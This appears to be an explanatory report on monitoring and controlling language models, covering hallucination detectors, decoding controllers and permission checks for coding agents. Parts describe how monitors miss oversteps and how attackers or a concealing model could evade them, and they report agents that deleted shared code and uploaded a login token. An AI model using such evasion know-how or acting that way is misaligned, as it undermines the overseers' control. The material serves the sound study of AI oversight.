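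Results also vary widely between tests. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.60 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, and 0.82 for the best run of a system that combines it with 30 other measurements. The combined system's developers made this comparison, but 0.60 is low enough to be a reason not to rely on semantic entropy alone without testing it first.

The method also takes a lot of compute, since each check requires generating about ten more answers and comparing them. Long answers take even more. To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer each question three more times.

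### Mistakes that the model repeats

Ten identical false answers have a semantic entropy of 0, the same as ten identical correct answers, because they form one group with a probability of 1. According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave the same answer all ten times in about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not cover such errors.

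In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors separately. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the original wrong one. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors where the answers varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers and the self-consistent errors were selected for having none.

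The probe results are more informative because a probe doesn't depend on disagreement between answers. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of questions had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors. Activations therefore contain some evidence of self-consistent errors, but less than of errors that vary.

Repeated errors may also be harder to eliminate by building larger models. On science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many repeated errors as smaller models, or slightly more. If newer models follow the same pattern, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of the errors that remain. The largest model compared had 72 billion weights and dates from 2024, so the trend may not extend to current models.

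A second model can help because it tends to make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues had a second model read each answer, trained a probe on its activations, and combined that probe's score with the score from the first model's probe. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93, but it requires running another model on every answer.

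### What activation probes find

Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on long answers in which a language model with web search had checked each name, date and reference. Each name's score is the highest score among its tokens. The table shows the share of errors found in Llama-3.3-70B's answers at a false positive rate of 10%.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with add-on modules |
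|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 55% | 86% | 95% |
| MATH (mathematical problems) | 40% | 69% | 65% |

The add-on modules are small sets of extra weights inside the main model, trained to make errors easier to detect. They can also change what the model writes. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, they lowered the score on the MMLU exam from 71% to 63%. A penalty for changing the model's output restored the score to 71% and left detection almost as good.

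A false positive rate of 10% is high for this purpose, because a long answer with 30 correct names and dates would get about three false flags. The labels are also imperfect. They matched a person's judgement in 84% of 50 cases. When the team planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them and also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The labels mainly cover single names and dates, so the probes may miss a false statement that links two real people.

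Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found that probes performed much worse. They asked seven small models 500 trivia questions and compared probes with a simple confidence measure based on the probabilities of the chosen tokens. The confidence measure was the better detector in all five models with at least 410 million weights. For the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-7B, the confidence measure had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the probe.

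The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Obeso and colleagues had about 25,000 training examples and found the clearest advantage for probes in long answers. On short trivia answers from the 8-billion-weight Llama, their linear probe did slightly worse than a simple entropy measure, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.94. Roy and colleagues argue that probes are useful mainly because they can flag a likely error before the model writes its first token, when the answer has no output probabilities yet. That early signal was weak, though, with an AUROC of 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B.

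Simple probes did much better in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), reaching AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.96 on three datasets. But a probe can learn differences in style between a benchmark's true and false texts. *PARALLAX* (2026) therefore compares 22 detection methods with a control that uses only the text, much like the word-counting check for probes of harmful requests. Results also vary by subject. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), AUROCs ranged from 0.54 for one model on computer code to 0.93 for another on science, even though each detector was trained and tested on the same subject.

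A probe trained on one model can check another model's answers, but it may not work on the other model's activations. In *CHORD* (2026), three kinds of detector did well on the model they were trained on, but fell close to chance when the researchers applied them directly to another model's activations. Obeso and colleagues instead kept each probe on its original model and had that model read answers written by other models. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the original model's own answers. This method works even when a closed model wrote the answers, but it requires running a second model.

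*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that probes miss some errors because activations reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether that knowledge is true. Invented details produce different activations from recalled ones, but a false association can be recalled in the same way as a correct answer. Such errors are more common on well-known topics, where readers may be less inclined to check.

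### Testing each claim against the sources

A source checker splits an answer into claims, finds the relevant text for each claim in the retrieved passages, and judges whether that text supports it. The checker works on claims because one sentence may contain both supported and unsupported facts. In an example from Mulakkayala and colleagues, an answer said that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source gave the possible prison term but not the date of arrest.

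They worked with RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 answers that six language models wrote from supplied documents. People marked the unsupported words in each answer. A fine-tuned Llama-2 model first flagged suspicious answers, and a program then split those into claims. For every claim, the language model Qwen-2.5-32B answered whether the source supported it, and the system calculated

P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

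A claim passed if the result was at least 0.5.

The first stage caught 740 of the 943 test answers with unsupported content and wrongly flagged 176 of the 1,757 clean ones. These numbers come from the best of five training runs, one of which produced no usable detector. The second stage was less precise. It caught 86% of the unsupported claims but flagged 27% of the supported ones. Its AUROC was 0.88, but only 40% of its flags were correct because supported claims were far more common. Flagging only claims with a support score below 0.1 raised that share to 46% but reduced the share of unsupported claims caught to 79%.

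Methods that need less compute measure how similar the answer is to the passages. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) linked each sentence to passages with a similar embedding, much as a retriever would. Its AUROCs were only 0.56 to 0.59, probably because a false sentence can reuse most of the words in its source. GPT-4's unsupported answers even appeared closer to the passages than its supported ones, but this could be due to chance, since only 4.4% of GPT-4's answers, or about six in a test set of 146, contained unsupported content.

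Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, check individual names, numbers and phrases in an answer by comparing each with the best passage on wording, meaning and numerical values. They repeat the comparison after small changes, such as removing punctuation or the strongest passage, and treat support that disappears as possibly accidental. They then train a language model on the results, and report an AUROC of 0.88 with Llama-2-13B. A fact that appears in only one passage could look suspicious, even if that passage states it clearly.

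Activations can also help detect lack of support. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces which earlier text contributed most to each part of an answer. Unsupported parts tend to depend more on what the model has just written and less on the documents. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a separate model to read the answer and trains a probe on that model's activations. The paper cautions that RAGTruth's annotators followed the same rules for the training and test data, so a good score can't show whether the probe detects lack of support or has only learned those rules.

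### Deleting or rewriting unsupported claims

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways to repair the 916 answers their detector had flagged. Of the 7,926 claims in these answers, 3,014 failed the check. The first method deleted the failed claims. The second replaced each one with a suitable fragment of the source, or deleted it if there was none. The third used a language model to rewrite each claim, checked the result, and used the other two methods if the rewrite failed.

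Deletion removed the whole statement about the woman's arrest, including the supported part about her possible prison term. Rewriting kept that part as "She could face 15 years in prison". Replacement sometimes made serious errors, such as replacing a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a sentence about its menu.

On average, deletion kept 64% of the text and rewriting kept 80%. The rewriting method replaced 913 of the failed claims with rewrites that passed the checks and 459 with source text, and deleted the remaining 1,642. All three methods edited 147 of the 176 answers that people had marked as clean. In this group, deletion kept 75% of the text and rewriting kept 90%.

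Three language models then judged the repaired answers, each labeling an answer hallucinatory if it found at least one unsupported passage. The last column shows how often each judge gave this label to unrepaired answers that people had marked as clean.

| Judge | No repair | Deletion | Source text | Rewriting | Clean answers, no repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% | 74.4% |
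| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% | 78.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Deletion left the fewest hallucinations, as counted by the judges, but also the least information. Rewriting kept more of the answer, including more material that the judges considered unsupported. Nobody tested which version readers would find most useful.

### How the choice of judge changes the result

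Rewriting reduced judged hallucination by 28.4 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, 20.9 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma. A developer could truthfully report any of these numbers. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (Qwen's runs from 25 to 32 points and Gemma's from 0.6 to 2.5). They account for chance in which answers were selected, but not for the choice of judge, so a narrow interval from one judge would leave out most of the uncertainty.

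Part of the spread comes from counting whole answers. Gemma flagged problems in almost every answer, and an answer would still count as hallucinatory if a repair removed three of its four flagged problems. Qwen's larger improvement may be partly due to the same model having chosen which claims to repair, since the repaired answers no longer contained the claims it had already rejected.

Some of the improvement in the last column of the table must come from removing material that people had accepted. If deletion had only made every answer as good as those that people had marked as clean, Qwen should still have labelled about 74% of them hallucinatory, but it labelled only 54%. The study does not show whether the annotators had missed errors in the accepted material or the deletion removed sound statements.

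All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, which is better evidence than any of the percentages. But a shorter answer gives a judge less to flag, so a claim of improvement is more convincing if several judges' ratings support it and the developer reports how much useful content remains.

### Declining to answer

A system can also say that it doesn't know instead of giving a doubtful answer. In 1970 Chow set out the standard rule for pattern-recognition systems. If the penalty is 1 for an error and t for an abstention, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − t. If t is 0.25, that chance must be at least 75%, which is also the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' scoring when a wrong answer loses 3 points.

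The rule assumes a known probability that the answer is right. A monitor's score usually ranks answers by risk without giving a reliable probability, so the operator has to choose a threshold by testing. With a stricter threshold, the system answers fewer questions and, if the monitor ranks answers well, a smaller share of its answers are wrong.

Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA by stopping Llama-3.3-70B whenever a token's score passed 0.5. The share of questions it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. For every 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, and correct answers fell from about 212 to 96.

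| | No monitor | With the probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions answered | 761 | 191 |
| Correct answers | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong answers | 549 | 95 |
| Errors among answers given | 72% | 50% |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers, but also 55% of the correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, the score is 212 − 549L without the probe and 96 − 95L with it. The probe improves the score when L is above about 0.26. When L is above about 1, the score is negative even with the probe, so giving no answers would be better. An error about a drug dose would surely deserve a larger penalty than that, so a hospital would need a much stricter threshold or a better monitor.

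SimpleQA is deliberately difficult for a model without web search, so a monitor would probably have to withhold fewer answers to ordinary questions. A better main model can also improve the trade-off. In OpenAI's test, gpt-5-thinking-mini without an added monitor answered more than twice the share of SimpleQA questions that Llama answered with the probe, at only slightly lower accuracy.

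## How do controllers steer what a model writes and does?

A controller can change the probability of each next word, rule words out, alter the main model's activations or decide what the system does next. The best recent evidence comes from permission checks on coding agents, which are language models that write software and run commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that its check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of real cases in which the agent overstepped. Controllers that change word probabilities have made text much less toxic but somewhat less fluent, mostly in tests on old models.

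### Changing the odds of the next word

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, steer a model by multiplying two probabilities for each candidate token:

p(token | text so far, property) ∝ p(token | text so far) × p(property | text so far, token)

The first factor comes from the main model, and the second comes from a small classifier that predicts whether the finished text will have a wanted property, such as politeness. The sign ∝ means the software rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

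Suppose an assistant should reply politely to a complaint and has three candidates for its first word.

| Candidate | Main model's probability | Classifier's score | Product | New probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Nonsense" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| "Actually" | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| "Thanks" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

"Thanks" has the highest classifier score, but "Actually" becomes the most likely word because the main model gave it three times the probability of "Thanks". "Nonsense" remains possible, so this method lowers the risk of a rude reply without eliminating it.

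The classifier learns from the beginnings of texts, each labelled by how the whole text turned out, so it can favour words that prepare for something later. Yang and Klein tested this on rhyming couplets. Given a first line by Shakespeare, the system had to write a second line with the right metre and rhyme that also ended a sentence. One line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables the system could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth.

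The main model, GPT-2 Medium, never met all the conditions by itself. A version fine-tuned for the task met them 21% of the time, and FUDGE met them 44% of the time. FUDGE also made the lines less natural, raising their perplexity from 44 to 71. Higher perplexity means that another language model finds the text harder to predict.

DExperts, from the same year, replaces the classifier with two more language models. The "expert" has learned from harmless comments and the "anti-expert" from toxic ones. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combine them with the main model as follows:

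new probability ∝ p_main × (p_expert / p_anti-expert)^α

The strength of the control, α, is set to 2, so the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's is squared. If the expert gives a word a probability of 0.02 and the anti-expert gives it 0.04, the ratio is one half, and the word's probability falls to a quarter of its original value before rescaling.

In tests of DExperts, GPT-2 Large continued 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times each. With DExperts, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to 13%, while perplexity rose from 25 to 32. Someone who reads only one continuation per prompt would see toxic text less often than these percentages suggest. If every prompt carried the same risk, the chance per continuation would have fallen from about 3% to 0.5%. That may be why human raters noticed less of a difference. Comparing pairs of continuations,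 they judged the DExperts one less toxic only 10% more often than the GPT-2 one, and found the two equally fluent.

FUDGE and DExperts both predate ChatGPT, and their successors mainly try to reduce the loss of fluency or the extra computation. FUDGE's classifier has to score up to 200 candidates for every token. *ECO Decoding* (2025) describes a later design that adds an output layer to the language model and scores the whole vocabulary at once. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) notes that DExperts has to run its additional models at every step.

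The trade-off with fluency has proved harder to remove. In *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), raising the control strength from 1 to 1.8 made the text less toxic but also less fluent. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) reports text that was less toxic than that of earlier methods and as fluent as the best of them, but the continuations were only 20 tokens long. An assistant's answer may run to hundreds of tokens, so small distortions have more room to build up.

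It is unclear how much these methods would add to a current chatbot. Safety training already makes such models far less likely to insult anyone, and the research still relies on older models. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication of DExperts, again used GPT-2 and the original expert models. The controller also needs the main model's token probabilities, and *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that this requirement limits the controller's use with closed models. The method may be better suited to narrower uses. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) uses FUDGE's approach to lower the probability of words that would turn a headline into clickbait.

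### Ruling words out

A stricter controller sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest. If it forbids "Nonsense" in the example above, "Actually" rises to 0.75 and "Thanks" to 0.25.

Developers mostly use this to enforce a format. The pharmacist's assistant might have to produce an order with a drug from the hospital's stock list, a number and a unit. At each step, software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid order and blocks the rest. The ordering system can read the answer as long as it isn't cut off.

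The guarantee depends on a rule that software can check on unfinished text. Yang and Klein mention Hafez, an earlier poetry system that enforces metre and rhyme this way and so could have succeeded every time in their test. Politeness can't be checked this way, because a sentence that begins politely can end in an insult.

Restricting a model's output to a format doesn't ensure that the output is true. An order for 300 mg has the same form as an order for 30 mg, and only one may be safe. A format can even cause false answers. If the form requires a drug and has no entry for "unknown", the main model has to name one even when the guideline doesn't cover the patient. A developer can avoid this by making "unknown" a valid entry.

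Forbidding tokens one at a time can also push the main model towards answers that it would rarely have chosen. Suppose it starts with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time. After A, only 1% of its continuations fit the format, and after B, all of them do. Without a controller, the model would write a valid answer starting with A with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and one starting with B with probability 0.1, so about 92% of its valid answers would start with B. But a controller that checks only whether a valid ending is still possible allows both tokens, so 90% of answers start with A and the controller then forces them into an unlikely ending. FUDGE's rule avoids this if its classifier is accurate, since it would score A at 0.01 and B at 1.

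### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering changes the numbers inside the main model instead of the probabilities that come out. Developers run the model on texts that have a property and texts that lack it, average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, v. While the model writes, software adds it to the activations a:

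a′ = a + αv

Karne used the same operation on a text classifier to test why it missed indirect requests. A controller might use the operation to make the main model more cautious or less likely to flatter.

Steering can disturb unrelated abilities because the model uses the same activations for many purposes. Suppose a later layer uses the weighted sum w · a to help with grammar or arithmetic. Steering adds αv to the activations a, which changes that sum by α(w · v). The change is zero only if w and v are at right angles. With v = (1, 0), w = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5, the sum changes by 3. Stronger steering therefore tends to disturb unrelated abilities more, and since α and v stay fixed, it does so on harmless requests too.

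PPLM, an early relative of this method from 2020, did badly in tests. At each token, it calculates a new change to the activations in whatever direction raises a classifier's score. When Liu and colleagues tested it on 1,000 prompts, the chance of a toxic continuation was 51.8%, compared with 52.0% for GPT-2 alone, while perplexity rose from 25 to 33. In a test of positive writing, PPLM raised the share of positive continuations from 50% to 53% and perplexity from 29 to 142. A fixed direction in a current model may work much better, so these results mainly show that the side effects can exceed the benefit.

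Changing a model's internals can also harm abilities other than fluency. The add-on modules that Obeso and colleagues tested lowered a Llama model's exam score, although they did not add a fixed direction. Anyone who makes such changes should therefore test the model's knowledge and reasoning before and after.

### Deciding whether to search

Other controllers choose the system's next step without changing the text. They may send a flagged request to another model, start a search, trigger a new draft or stop an action.

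Searching for every question wastes time and can mislead a model that already knew the answer. Self-RAG, from 2023, trains the main model to write special tokens that control when it searches. FLARE, from the same year, starts a search when the main model's token probabilities fall below a threshold. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Small Models, Big Insights*, instead ask a smaller model. Their system, SlimPLM, works in three steps:

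1. The small model drafts an answer.
2. A fine-tuned judge reads the question and the draft and predicts whether the larger main model will know the answer. If so, the main model answers without a search.
3. Otherwise, the system splits the draft into claims, turns each into a search query and keeps only the queries that the judge thinks need outside information.

The judge was trained on questions that had reference answers. A question was labeled "known" if the small model's draft contained enough of the reference answer. This relies on large and small models storing many of the same facts, which is plausible because they are trained on similar text.

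The table gives the share of 400 questions in each set that the main model answered correctly.

| Question set | Main model | No search | Always search | SlimPLM |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | Llama-2-70B | 55.0% | 56.0% | 62.3% |
| Natural Questions | Qwen-72B | 53.8% | 52.8% | 57.8% |
| ASQA | Llama-2-70B | 62.5% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| ASQA | Qwen-72B | 58.5% | 57.0% | 62.3% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-2-70B | 90.8% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
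| TriviaQA | Qwen-72B | 90.3% | 87.8% | 92.3% |
| MuSiQue | Llama-2-70B | 11.5% | 10.5% | 13.0% |
| MuSiQue | Qwen-72B | 11.8% | 7.8% | 9.8% |

Always searching gave lower accuracy than never searching in six of the eight rows, and SlimPLM beat both in six. Some of these differences are small, and a gap of two percentage points is only eight questions. SlimPLM also writes better search queries than the user's own words, so deciding when to search accounts for only part of the gain. On MuSiQue, where a question needs several linked facts, Qwen did best without searching.

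Mishra and colleagues survey newer designs in which the main model itself decides when to search. In these designs, an early false conclusion can affect every later query. A separate limit on the number of steps keeps the model from searching indefinitely.

### Trying again after a failed check

LLM-Augmenter, a 2023 system from Microsoft researchers, was an early attempt to combine monitoring, retrieval and a controller. It retrieved evidence and checked the main model's draft against it. If the draft failed the check, the system sent the model feedback and prompted it for another draft.

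How much a retry helps depends on how accurate the check is. Suppose 70% of drafts are correct, and the check flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. Of 100 first drafts, 63 correct and 6 wrong ones pass, and 31 fail. If the system keeps retrying until every question has a draft that passes, and each new draft has the same chance of being correct, about 91 of the 100 final answers are correct.

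Together, the check and the retries reduce the number of wrong answers from 30 to 9. The check alone would reduce it to 6, but each retry produces a new draft whose errors might pass the check. In exchange, the retries let the system answer the 31 questions it would otherwise have declined.

In practice, drafts are not independent. Feedback can make the second draft better than the first, which is what LLM-Augmenter was designed for. But models repeat some errors every time they answer. A retry won't fix those errors, and a checker that wrongly passes one of them will probably pass it again.

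### Permission checks for coding agents

A wrong action can do more damage than a wrong sentence. In incidents Anthropic logged internally, one agent deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. CaMeL limits such damage by setting the agent's plan before it reads any documents. A permission check instead evaluates each action when the agent proposes it.

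Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally needed the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic suspected that many had stopped reading them. Its alternative, auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A classifier, itself a language model, checks all other actions, including commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so these can't persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the documents the agent has read, so instructions hidden in them can't reach it.

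The classifier has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model writes out its reasoning before it decides.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

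The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more than twice as many real oversteps through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

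When the controller blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person. Even if the controller wrongly blocks only 0.4% of the harmless actions it checks, a session with 100 such actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong block, assuming the errors are independent.

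OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most commands in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks they can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found another way to proceed in four cases and asked the user in the other three.

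The reviewer denied 90.3% of invented examples of overstepping. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, though some of the remaining 0.9% may have been dangerous requests that users had approved carelessly. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

### Is the automatic check better than a person?

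In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for many customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode missed only six of the commands that the testers blocked, so the two together would have stopped 943. The testers also became less careful over time, blocking about 17% of the commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts.

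The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer guarding a company's live database would probably do better. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes. The experiment is good evidence against relying on people who click through dozens of prompts, as many seem to do.

Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to attack agents with instructions hidden in web pages and other outside text. None of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. However, the average success rate was only 0.09% even with permission checks turned off, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks and auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. The same test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, which reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%, from 19.0% with full access to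 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test on harder cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests with clear goals but unclear limits, such as a request to clean up files without specifying exactly which ones. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 37% of all actions were edits inside the project, which it allows without a check. Of the 160 actions the classifier did check, it still missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

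The main difficulty may be working out what the user allowed, which would explain why these results differ. The 89% comes from commands that were plainly dangerous, and the 17% miss rate from ordinary work. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose requests that left permission unclear, and they tested auto mode in April, before Anthropic strengthened it. In a later exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project, such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate on simulated attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

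### Harm that the command does not show

The effects of some commands can't be determined from their text. The command `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but each project defines it separately, and in one project it might delete the source code. A monitor that checks only the command's text can't distinguish these cases.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a controller called Caper that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's sandbox, cuts off the network and runs the command. A language model then reads a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

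The researchers tested Caper on SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks with a risk of harm, and on 102 tasks in which they hid the harm inside a tool. Each hidden-harm task had a matching version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Check | SABER: harm done | SABER: completed safely | Hidden harm: harm done | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | – |
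| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two rows for Claude Code give the fairest comparison because they differ only in the check. Both used the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and an OpenAI model as the judge, so the figures for auto mode do not describe the product Anthropic sells.

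Observing the effects helped Caper's judge more than being strict did. Without the report, the judge blocked 62% of the safe twins. When it predicted the effects from the files instead of observing them, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked 62% of the safe twins, probably because predictions left the effects uncertain.

Caper also prevents some useful work. For every 1,000 SABER tasks, it would reduce harmful outcomes from 197 to 67, but would also reduce safely completed tasks from 574 to 486. It adds a small delay, a median of about three seconds per decision, nearly all of it from the judge.

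Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to Caper. A malicious tool could detect the sandbox and delay its attack, or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. With the network cut off, a command that needs an outside service can't finish its trial run. If the operator allows the connection, Caper can't take back a message the command has sent.

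## What should happen when a monitor fires, and what do false alarms cost?

When a monitor flags a harmless request, sending it to a weaker model is usually much better for the user than refusing it. Anthropic chose this fallback for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered it. For one kind of request, Anthropic instead planned to weaken the answers without telling the user, but it dropped the plan within two days of the launch.

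### What each response costs and reveals

| Response | Cost to a legitimate user | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No answer | This wording failed |
| Stop mid-answer | Half an answer, or a half-finished action | Roughly where the answer crossed the threshold |
| Fall back, with a notice | An answer from a weaker model | This wording failed |
| Weaken the answer silently | A worse answer that looks normal | Little, unless the attacker can check the answer |
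| Send the case to a person | Delay, and a stranger reads the request | Little until the person decides |

A false alarm can lose far fewer successes if a weaker model takes over the task than if the system refuses it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks in a command line. Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without some of its monitors, scored 88.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over after a flag, scored 82.7%. If a monitor wrongly flagged 100 such tasks, refusing them all would lose about 88 successes, while falling back to Opus 4.8 would lose about five.

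The actual loss seems to have been larger. Fable 5 fell back in 20.9% of trials and scored 84.3%, 3.7 points below Mythos 5. If the whole difference came from the fallback trials, Fable 5 lost about 18 successes per 100 such trials. The monitors may have flagged the tasks where the stronger model has its greatest advantage, or switching models partway through may itself do some harm. Chance could also explain part of the difference, since the test has only 89 tasks.

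When a monitor fires and a weaker model takes over, the switch can last beyond the flagged request. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, that the flagged text stays in the conversation, so sending it to Fable 5 again triggers the monitor again. They advise developers to keep the rest of the conversation on the weaker model. One question about a virus could therefore lower the quality of an hour of unrelated work.

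When a monitor fires, Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically and show a notice. A company that uses Fable 5 through Anthropic's API gets a refusal unless its software requests a fallback in every call. The company receives a record of which model answered, but its customers see this only if the company passes it on.

Stopping an answer partway may be the only option when it starts out harmless and then turns harmful. With Anthropic's automatic fallback, the weaker model continues from the text already sent, so an attacker keeps whatever the stronger model wrote.

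Attackers can tell from a refusal or a visible fallback whether their latest attempt worked. In tests by Ma and colleagues, attackers needed only this information to start getting past the PIGuard filter. An operator can make attempts more expensive by charging for blocked requests. Anthropic does this for some requests that it blocks before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which covers the later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 100,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each would cost $10,000, while a legitimate user would pay 10 cents for a false alarm of the same length. Anthropic limits these charges to blocks by the monitors with its lowest false positive rates.

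Sending cases to a person works only when there are few of them. The hypothetical monitor from the section on measurement raised 10,890 alerts per million requests, more than nine in ten of them false. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 363 hours. A person is more useful for deciding whether an agent should take a rare, irreversible action, where waiting an hour may be acceptable. Reviewers can also look for patterns of misuse afterwards, without making anyone wait.

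### One model in two products

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software, with the cybersecurity monitors removed. According to Anthropic's launch post, Fable 5's monitors covered three areas in which a flagged request would go to Opus 4.8:

- cybersecurity, including finding and exploiting software flaws;
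- biology and chemistry, where most requests fell back, harmless or not;
- distillation by competitors, who collect the model's answers in bulk.

The system card described a fourth area, help with building leading language models, for which Anthropic at first chose the hidden response.

The cybersecurity monitor combines a probe with a text classifier, as Anthropic's earlier system against weapons did.

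In July, Anthropic said it wanted to block cybersecurity requests that were plainly criminal, such as writing ransomware, and risky ones that were part of a security professional's ordinary work, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it. The monitor also blocked a large share of low-risk requests, because Anthropic had set a wide "safety margin" to avoid missing dangerous ones.

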